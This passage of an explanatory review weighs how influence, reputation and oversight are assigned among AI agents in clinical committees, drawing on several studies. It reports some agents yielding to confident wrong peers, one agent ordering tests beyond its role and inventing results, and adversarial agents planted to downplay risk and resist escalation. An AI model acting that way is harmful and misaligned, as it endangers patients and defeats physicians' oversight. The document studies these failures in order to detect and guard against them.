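| Programming, under attack | 51.8% | 73.9% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Emotions (exact match), no attack | 18.5% | 21.5% | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| Emotions (exact match), under attack | 10.7% | 19.6% | 12.4% | 21.2% |

MiniRep's advantage is large in mathematics and small or absent elsewhere. Beta reputation did slightly better under attack on a measure of emotion labelling that gives partial credit. It also led slightly in mathematics with only weaker agents, 36.0 to 35.7 percent.

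The results for Beta and EigenTrust are perhaps more useful to a clinic, which is more likely to have mediocre agents than malicious ones. Without an attack, both did worse than equal votes in mathematics and programming. Like MiniRep, they used only seven of the ten agents. In mathematics, seven agents chosen at random scored 56.3 percent, so choosing and weighting agents by past performance seems to have added nothing. Beta helped mainly when some agents were deliberately wrong.

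MiniRep's lead over the older methods doesn't show that it keeps better records of past performance, because it examined current answers before voting and they didn't. All the systems learned from the small model's estimates of quality, never from the correct answers. The 112 conditions reused the same 100 tasks, and the researchers don't claim statistical significance. MiniRep's detector flagged only about 35 percent of the corrupted answers in mathematics and 10 percent in programming. A clinic would need a verifier that could judge prescribing decisions, and if it had a reliable one, it might not need the committee.

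### Deliberative Curation

Johnson's protocol, from June 2026, is for AI agents that decide which contributions to accept into a shared knowledge base. It is unusual because one reputation score affects both influence and authority. An agent's voting weight is

w = γ × local reputation + (1 − γ) × global trust

where local reputation is a Beta score, global trust comes from EigenTrust, and γ sets the balance between them. The weight must stay between a lower and an upper limit. A newcomer votes at the lower limit, may not review others' work, and has its own contributions sent to a separate queue for closer checking. With enough experience and a high enough local score it earns the right to review, and a still higher score lets it dispute accepted material.

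This is similar to letting the renewal agent act alone once its score reaches a threshold, while also giving its vote more weight on the committee. It is simple to administer, but a mistake in the score would increase both the agent's authority and its influence, and the other agents would be less able to outvote it.

A more basic problem is that an agent gains reputation when its vote matches the final decision and loses it when it doesn't, even if that decision is wrong. Suppose the clinic's three independent agents decide by simple majority. The first agent matches the final decision in 87 percent of cases and each of the others in 79 percent, so a 20-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 8 points. The first agent is outvoted in 13 percent of cases, and in 62 percent of those it was right. If the two weaker agents are copies of each other, they win every vote, while the best agent matches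 the final decision in only 66 percent of cases. The software would then steadily shift influence to the worse agents.

Johnson acknowledges that the argument for the protocol is circular, because it assumes that honest agents already have most of the weight and concludes that the system will reinforce this. The protocol has some protections, such as hiding votes until everyone has voted so that agents can't copy one another. The simulation also strongly penalizes agents that approved an item if a later dispute leads to its removal. That penalty helps only if someone finds the mistake. A wrong renewal that nobody questions would keep raising the score of every agent that voted for it.

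Johnson tested part of the protocol on 100 simulated agents, which followed simple behavioural rules and weren't language models. With 40 percent honest agents, 82.6 percent of the accepted items were good, compared with 79.1 percent under a simple majority. With 25 percent honest agents, the figures were 80.7 and 74.0 percent. Removing reputation weights lowered the share of good items by 3.2 points with 40 percent honest agents and by 6.9 points with 25 percent. Letting agents see each other's votes lowered it by more than 8 points in both cases. A clinic with an existing committee could hide votes much more easily than maintain reputations, so it should probably hide votes first.

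In a replay of human ratings from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, the protocol matched the official outcome 1.5 percentage points more often than a simple majority did on notes with 5 to 15 ratings. On notes with more than 200 ratings, it matched the outcome 3.2 points less often than the majority did.

### What clinical use would require

Neither MiniRep nor Deliberative Curation is a clinical system, and neither paper reports a test with patients or medical records. It is unclear whether any hospital already adjusts agents' weights by past performance. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a study of clinical question answering, combined models in groups of three and gave each model an equal vote.

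A clinic would first need separate weights for different tasks and patients. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's reputation has to reflect the context because its reliability varies with the prompt, the tools and the task. An agent could be the best of the three on simple renewals and the worst on patients with kidney disease. But each separate weight would be based on fewer cases. With three tasks and four patient groups, 1,200 scored cases would average only 100 per combination.

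One remedy is to estimate the agent's accuracy for each patient group by starting from its overall record. Suppose an agent is right 90 percent of the time overall but in only 6 of its first 10 kidney cases. If the clinic counts the overall record as 20 earlier cases, 18 of them right, the estimate for kidney patients is 24/30, or 80 percent. As more kidney cases arrive, the overall record affects the estimate less. This is sensible when the agent's accuracy differs modestly between groups, but it would be slow to reveal that an agent was dangerous for one of them.

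Because clinical outcomes often arrive late, the weights will lag behind changes in the agents' performance. If feedback takes a month, a committee making 40 decisions per working day will make about 840 more after a faulty update to an agent before the first result can change the weights. A physician may check a referral the next day, while harm from a renewal takes months to appear, so updating the weights on whichever results arrive first would base them mainly on referrals. The clinic should wait until it has results for a whole batch of cases before updating the weights.

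Capping an agent's weight protects against the failure of a trusted agent. If the clinic caps the first agent's weight so that the other two can always outvote it, accuracy falls from 90 to 86.8 percent while all three agents work normally. If the first agent's accuracy then drops to 50 percent, the capped committee is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the uncapped one. If all errors are equally bad, the cap is worthwhile only when the first agent is failing in this way for more than about 14 percent of cases. A clinic that can detect a failure within days might therefore do better without a cap, while one that waits months for outcomes has more reason to use one.

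Log-odds weights also need a lower limit. An agent that is right 40 percent of the time gets a weight of −0.41, so the software counts its vote to renew as a vote to refer. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that negative weights are mathematically optimal but can be problematic in real life. If the company repaired the agent so that most of its votes were correct, the software would still reverse them until the agent's measured accuracy rose above 50 percent. A minimum weight of zero prevents these reversals.

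A person should approve large changes, but the size of a change in weight is a poor measure of its effect on decisions. If the first agent's estimated accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent, its weight more than doubles, but no decision changes because it could already outvote the other two combined. If the first agent instead stays at 90 percent and the estimate for each of the other two rises from 74 to 76 percent, their combined weight rises from 2.09 to 2.31. That is enough to outvote the first agent, and about 11 percent of decisions change.

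The clinic can measure the effect of new weights by replaying past requests with the old and new versions, as it would for a software update. Before a major change, it could also run the new weights on live requests without acting on the results. Even an automatic cut in one agent's weight needs this check, since it gives the other agents more influence. If an agent suddenly looks unreliable, the safest immediate response is probably to send every disagreement between agents to a physician until someone has reviewed the new weights.

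## Experiments with groups of clinical agents

The weighting formulas treat each agent's answer as independent, but in many clinical systems the agents read one another's answers and discuss the case before a vote or a chair decides it. An agent can then affect the result by changing the other agents' answers, whatever the weight of its own vote. Several recent experiments tested whether the agents that gain influence this way are the ones that are right.

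### Wrong answers from one peer or two

In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) asked an agent the same medical question twice, once alone and once after seeing one or two peers' answers. The peers were scripted to give a wrong answer that the agent had not chosen when alone. This design directly applies the practical test of influence.

One peer that stated a wrong answer without reasons changed the agent's answer in none of 20 cases. Two peers that stated the same wrong answer, also without reasons, changed it in 15 of 40, and in 12 of those 15 the agent had been right on its own. With only 20 cases, the true success rate for a single peer could still be as high as about 14 percent. A single peer also did far better when it gave reasons. On a harder set of questions, one peer that tied its wrong answer to details of the patient's case persuaded the agent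 73 percent of the time, and two such peers did so 85 percent of the time.

The peers' tone also mattered. In 100 cases, the agent adopted a wrong answer 42 times when the peers stated it confidently and 14 times when they hedged. The source and the answer were the same, so the difference came entirely from the wording. A member of the clinic's renewal committee that writes more assertively than the others could gain influence that its record doesn't justify and that a table of weights wouldn't show.

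The instructions to the agent had the largest effect. On 120 hard questions, it adopted the peers' wrong answer 64 percent of the time when the prompt gave no guidance on how to treat the discussion, 37 percent when the prompt warned that peers might be wrong, and 12 percent when it invited critical review. Inviting critical review helped less on two other sets of text cases, lowering adoption from 74 to 28 percent and from 72 to 37 percent. A clinic could add such an instruction in minutes, but it should first check that the agent doesn't also start rejecting good advice. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues don't report whether this happens.

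Agents yielded to peers even more readily on images and tables of data. One experiment used 150 chest X-rays that showed a medical device, such as a tube. The agent recognised the device on 143 of them when working alone. After two peers presented as senior radiologists gave the wrong reading, it got 85 of those 143 wrong. When the task was to predict from 115 intensive-care records whether each patient would die in hospital, the agent adopted the answer of two senior peers every time, including in 82 cases that it had answered correctly alone.

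A false flag from an automated pre-screening system could have a similar effect on an agent working without peers. It raised adoption of the wrong answer by 22 to 53 percentage points on text cases, but changed the agent's answer on only 1 of the 150 X-rays with devices. A drug-interaction checker that sends its results to the renewal committee might therefore have more influence than some members, even without a vote.

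### Asking the agent again in private

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues built a separate program, the "referee", to detect answers that an agent took from its peers. The referee identifies the answer the peers support and, if the agent agrees with them, asks the agent the same question again without the discussion. If the agent then gives a different answer, the referee flags the case. The referee doesn't try to answer the clinical question itself and doesn't need the correct answer.

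They compared the referee with two simpler detectors. A "gate" flags every case where the agent agrees with its peers. A "judge", a language model from the same family, reads the discussion and decides whether the agent gave in. The table gives each detector's precision (the share of its flags that were right), followed by its false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Medical exam questions | Chest X-rays | Intensive-care records |
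|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 38% / 100% | 56% / 94% | 71% / 100% |
| Judge | 100% / 0% | 56% / 94% | 75% / 79% |
| Referee | 68% / 11% | 88% / 13% | 71% / 22% |

The judge did best on exam questions, where it also found 93 percent of the adoptions. It was no better than the gate on X-rays, but it was given only the text of the discussion, not the images. The referee was more dependable across the three types of case. It found 79 percent of the adoptions on the X-rays and all of them in the exam questions and records, though it found all of them only because of how the experiment defined an adoption.

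The referee's false alarms on exam questions came from a control in which both peers gave the correct answer. Under the referee's rule, a flag in this control means that the agent did not give the correct answer in private but gave it after hearing its peers. The referee therefore detects both good and bad influence. Automatically replacing every flagged answer with the private one would undo useful corrections, so a clinic should send flagged cases to a physician instead.

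There could be many false alarms. The 11 percent is 7 false alarms in 65 cases, but in 25 of those cases the agent appears to have resisted wrong peers, and the referee's rule can never flag such cases. The false alarm rate when the peers were right would then be 7 in 40, or 17.5 percent. Suppose two members of the renewal committee agree on a wrong answer in 50 of 1,000 requests and on the right answer in the other 950. If the third member behaved as in the experiment, it would adopt about 19 of the wrong answers, and the referee would flag all 19 along with about 166 good decisions. A physician would read 185 cases to find 19 errors. This is still much less work than reading all 1,000, and renewals are probably easier than exam questions, which should mean fewer false alarms.

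All the agents in the study were Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, Flash-Lite. Other models may be easier or harder to sway, and a committee of models from several families might behave differently. The referee also can't detect an error that an agent makes both alone and in a group. The image results are less reliable than the text results. The X-ray figures in the table rest on 35 images from only ten patients. On another set of X-rays, an independent rerun disagreed with the original result in about half of 417 cases, which Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues trace to a software version that changed how marks appeared on the films.

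### Repetition and role labels in 14,400 cases

Experiments with scripted peers test how an agent responds to a planted error. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied unscripted agents in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They ran six published designs for medical committees on 100 questions from each of six datasets, using four language models for the text questions and four for the image questions, for a total of 14,400 cases. All the agents in a committee used the same model. A separate model audited the discussions at fixed points without interfering.

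In 98.42 percent of cases, the auditor found at least one agent that repeated an initial view instead of going back to the evidence. The figure for individual checks was 86.89 percent, because one repetition is enough to count a whole case. Repeating a correct view does no direct harm. But if three agents vote to renew lisinopril and two of them only restated what the first said about the kidney test, all three votes depend on a single reading of the test.

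In 28.76 percent of cases, the agent that combined the opinions into a final answer accepted a claim because of the role assigned to the agent that made it, without checking the claim against the case. In one example, two specialists kept the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the combining agent followed a third specialist labelled "Radiology". The label was only a line in a prompt, and every agent ran on the same model, so there was little reason to think that "Radiology" read scans better than the others.

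Majorities could be just as misleading. On one brain scan, an agent in the radiology role correctly noticed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but was overruled by two agents that called them normal. The auditor found that a wrong majority suppressed a correct minority in 5.11 percent of all cases. This figure understates how often committees suppressed a correct minority when there was one, because most cases presumably had none.

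Both problems were more common in later rounds. Between the first and third attempts to combine opinions, deference to roles rose from 35.30 to 68.75 percent of checks, and suppression of a correct minority rose from about 4 percent to between 17 and 19 percent. Longer discussion may have made the agents worse, but the designs that use several rounds generally stop once the agents agree, so the third round consists mostly of difficult cases. The comparison can't separate the effect of longer discussion from the effect of harder cases.

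Medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's verdicts. They rejected 48 of the 200 positive verdicts and found 6 failures among the 200 negative ones. If that record held for role labels, the true figure would be about 24 percent rather than 29. This is still a large share, and the committees' gains in accuracy do little to offset it. Zhu and colleagues found that committees improved unevenly on a single model answering alone, and many scored lower than it when it was already strong.

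### Changing only the chair

When one agent chairs the discussion and makes the decision, the other agents' votes may hardly matter. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents and gave it 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. Every run used the same agent reports on each patient's history, scans and risks, word for word. Only the instructions to the chair and its deputy changed.

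The chair had a consultative, autocratic or avoidant personality, or no set personality. The autocratic chair, for example, had instructions to decide quickly and reject objections briskly. Each version considered every case three times.

| Chair | Operate now | Surgery planned, now or later | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set personality | 57% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
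| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

With the same evidence, the share of runs that ended in immediate surgery ranged from 2 to 93 percent. The chairs disagreed mostly about timing, since nearly all of them planned surgery eventually. The autocratic chair ordered 0.7 further tests per run, the neutral chair 2.8, and the avoidant chair 5.1.

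One patient, a 75-year-old man, had both a compressed spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain, and either could explain his trouble walking. The neutral chair reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. In real life, surgeons performed that operation, but his walking kept worsening over the following year and he then needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

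A chair told to decide quickly can be expected to do so, and few hospitals would write such instructions. Milder prompts that described only the chair's character, with no rules about conduct, still had more than half the effect. With these prompts, the autocratic chair chose immediate surgery in 77.5 percent of runs and the avoidant chair in 15 percent. On a subset of ten cases, replacing the language model behind the chair and deputy changed the rate of immediate surgery by 3 to 20 points, less than the autocratic and avoidant instructions did. A clinic that retests its committee after a model update should therefore also retest it after anyone edits the chair's prompt.

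The experiment can't show which chair was right, because the published treatment was one team's choice and Bai and colleagues didn't use it as a reference standard. The deputy's instructions changed along with the chair's, so the effects can't be attributed to the chair alone.

### The best agents and the best system

Some committees divide the work among their agents. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether choosing the agent with the best record for each task produces the best system. It used real records of 2,400 patients with one of four causes of abdominal pain, such as appendicitis. One agent requested examinations and tests, a second classified laboratory results as high, normal or low, and a third made the diagnosis.

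Eight language models each performed three tasks on half the cases. GPT-4o scored highest at requesting tests, GPT-4.1 at classifying results and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis. A system combining these three models correctly diagnosed 67.65 percent of the other 1,190 patients. The best other combination reached 77.39 percent, and the best single model doing all three tasks reached 75.63 percent. The system of top scorers outperformed only 2 of the 25 other combinations and 1 of the 8 single models.

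The gap of almost ten points somewhat overstates the rival's advantage, because the rival was the best of 25 on the same cases used to measure the gap. A fairer comparison may be with the systems that used one model for all three roles, whose median was 74.29 percent after Bedi and colleagues excluded one very poor performer. The system of winners was still almost seven points below that median.

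The best combination used two of the same models in reversed roles, with Gemini requesting and classifying the tests and GPT-4o making the diagnosis. The logs partly explain why the order mattered. In the system of winners, GPT-4o stopped requesting tests too early in 84 cases. Gemini then tried to order tests itself, which its role didn't allow, and invented results in 165 cases. In the best combination, Gemini stopped requesting tests too early in 23 cases, and the system invented results in five.

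Part of the problem was how the researchers chose the first winner. They divided the number of recommended kinds of test each requesting agent covered by the number of tests it ordered, which rewards stopping early. Across all 34 systems, this score had practically no correlation with diagnostic accuracy. The diagnostic winner's lead was also small, 78.0 to 76.5 percent. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against choosing agents by convenient task scores, but weaker evidence that good individual agents generally work badly together.

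The models are now old. Zhang and colleagues report that their on-premise diagnostic agent reached 83.8 percent accuracy on the same hospital dataset with one newer model making the diagnosis. The scoring rules may differ, but using a better model may well have raised accuracy more than finding a better way of combining models.

A clinic that scores agents individually may give more influence to those with higher scores even as its final decisions get worse. Suppose the renewal clinic has one agent that summarises records and another that decides. If the clinic scores summaries on brevity and accuracy, the top agent might be one that leaves out anything uncertain, including a doubtful kidney test that the second agent needed. The clinic could instead change one agent at a time and score the final decisions on the same past requests. Eight candidate models and three roles give 512 possible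 combinations (8³), but only 21 ways to change a single agent in the current system (3 × 7).

### Sending cases upward by risk

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, assigned credit to agents in roughly this way, by removing them and measuring how the whole system changed. Their system, TAO, adjusts the amount of review to each case. It assigns agents with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist to three tiers. Each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, reports its confidence, explains its reasoning and recommends whether to send the case to a higher tier.

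The case goes to the next tier if any agent requests it or if the agents in the tier decide together to escalate. The higher tier can accept the case or return it with comments, and a final agent combines all the opinions. TAO can also escalate a case to a human. It often did so when its agents reported high confidence, including above 0.90, that the case was dangerous. A clinic that escalated only uncertain cases would miss these. If the renewal agent is highly confident that a patient on apixaban has had a stroke, a physician needs to know immediately.

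Removing all the first-tier agents reduced safety scores the most, and removing the single third-tier agent reduced them the least. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, while putting the weakest there did worse. In a hospital hierarchy, by contrast, the most senior doctor usually sees the patient last.

This is probably because the upper tiers can't correct mistakes in cases that never reach them. Suppose the first tier escalates 80 percent of dangerous renewals and the second recognises 95 percent of those it receives. Together they stop 76 percent. A perfect second tier would raise this only to 80 percent, while a first tier that escalated 95 percent would raise it to about 90 percent. A clinic with one strong model and one cheap one should therefore probably use the strong one for the first screen.

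The evidence that TAO is safer is modest. With the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had the best average on all five safety tests in the main comparison, but on one of them it led by 92.0 to 91.3 percent, well within the variation between runs. Its lead was larger on medical triage, 62.0 to 57.1 percent, but accuracy on that test meant choosing the action that fitted a specified ethical principle when resources were scarce, which is a different skill from recognising a sick patient. In a separate small study, feedback from clinicians raised TAO's triage accuracy from 40 to 60 percent, which supports keeping a human at the highest level of oversight.

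TAO also depends on agents to report danger. Kim and colleagues added agents instructed to play down risk and resist escalation. Safety fell as the number of these agents grew, though less than in two rival systems. An agent that underestimates risk by mistake could reduce safety in a similar way. The clinic can guard against this with a few escalation rules outside the agents' control, such as sending every request for a blood thinner to a physician.

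### Consistency as a signal

Another way to set authority case by case is to ask one agent the same question several times and measure how consistent its answers are, as Zhang and colleagues did. A correctly answered case scored higher on consistency than an incorrectly answered one about 86 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the model's own probability estimates. On the harder set of published case reports, the figure for consistency fell to 72 percent.

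Bai and colleagues' results show that this signal can mislead. Their autocratic chair gave the same ruling in all three runs for 85 percent of cases, but it chose immediate surgery 93 percent of the time, so three rulings drawn at random in those proportions would agree in 81 percent of cases (0.933³ + 0.067³). Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to three or more sets of answers, was 0.20 for the autocratic chair and 0.31 for the neutral one. The sample is too small to show a real difference between the two, but the autocratic chair's higher raw agreement came from its preference for surgery, and it would have been just as consistent if that preference were wrong.

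This objection doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' result, because they measured whether consistency separated right answers from wrong ones. An agent that always gave the same diagnosis would be perfectly consistent, so its consistency couldn't distinguish the cases it got right. Consistency is probably a much weaker signal for simple renewals than for a choice among seven diseases. An agent that approved renewals at random, with a 95 percent chance each time, would give the same answer in all three runs for 86 percent of requests. Before the clinic relies on consistency, it should check that the agent is less consistent on the renewals it gets wrong.

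Repeated runs of one agent have an advantage over a committee discussion because no run has access to another's output. When Zhang and colleagues added a second agent to criticise the first one's diagnosis, accuracy was 87.1 percent, compared with 88.4 percent without it. More independent runs did help to select safe cases. With three runs and a consistency threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 51.7 percent of cases and made seven errors. With ten runs at the same threshold, it kept 46.3 percent and made one error. That is one error in about 255 cases, which is still compatible with a true error rate of around 2 percent. Five runs also use about five times as much computing as one.

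When the researchers withheld the patient's initial history, confident language was a poorer guide to accuracy than consistency was. The agent's reasoning about pneumonia sounded more certain, but its accuracy fell. Peers also adopt confident wrong answers three times as often as hedged ones. Together, these findings are a good argument against weighting votes by how sure an agent sounds.

In one case of high blood calcium, the agent consistently diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the patient had an overactive parathyroid gland. To limit the harm from such errors, a clinic could combine the two kinds of routing, letting the renewal agent act alone only when its repeated answers agree and the drug is low-risk.

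### What benchmark cases leave out

The experiments with planted errors measure how agents respond when their peers are wrong, but not how often that happens. If two members of a committee agreed on a wrong answer in 1 percent of renewals, and the third gave in 37.5 percent of the time, the third would give in on about 4 renewals in 1,000. If the two agreed on a wrong answer in 10 percent of renewals, it would give in on about 38 in 1,000. A clinic can learn which figure is closer only from its own requests.

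Some mistakes also can't be observed in selected cases. Every patient in Bedi and colleagues' dataset had one of four diseases, but an emergency department sees many people whose abdominal pain has another cause or no cause that anyone finds. A system could score well on the dataset and still order needless scans for those patients. Bai and colleagues' 20 patients came from published reports, which may have been in the models' training data, and the agents worked from short summaries without the films.

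The listed answer isn't always the right standard either. Physicians reviewed 181 of Zhang and colleagues' cases and found that in 4.4 percent the agent's diagnosis was clinically valid although it differed from the hospital record. In other cases, doctors had reached the listed diagnosis only after later tests. An agent that recognises a probable heart attack on arrival has performed well, even if the patient turns out to have a different heart condition that looks the same at first.

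No patient's treatment in these experiments depended on an agent's answer. Most of the tests ended once the agents answered, while a deployed agent has to act, follow up and sometimes wait weeks for a result. Zhu and colleagues point out that their questions leave out changing test results, patients' preferences and the pressures of a working clinic. A committee that defers to a role label on an exam question might do better or worse when a pharmacist can question its decision.

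None of these experiments raised or lowered an agent's influence as its record grew, which is their biggest gap for revising influence. They show that influence can go to agents that don't deserve it, but they don't test whether any weighting formula would correct this over time.

During silent running, a clinic could start to test whether discussion improves the agents' votes. It would record each agent's vote before the agents see one another's, record it again after the discussion, and compare both with an expert panel's decisions. If, over 1,000 requests, the discussion corrected 20 wrong votes but changed 50 correct votes to wrong ones, the clinic should count the first votes and drop the discussion.
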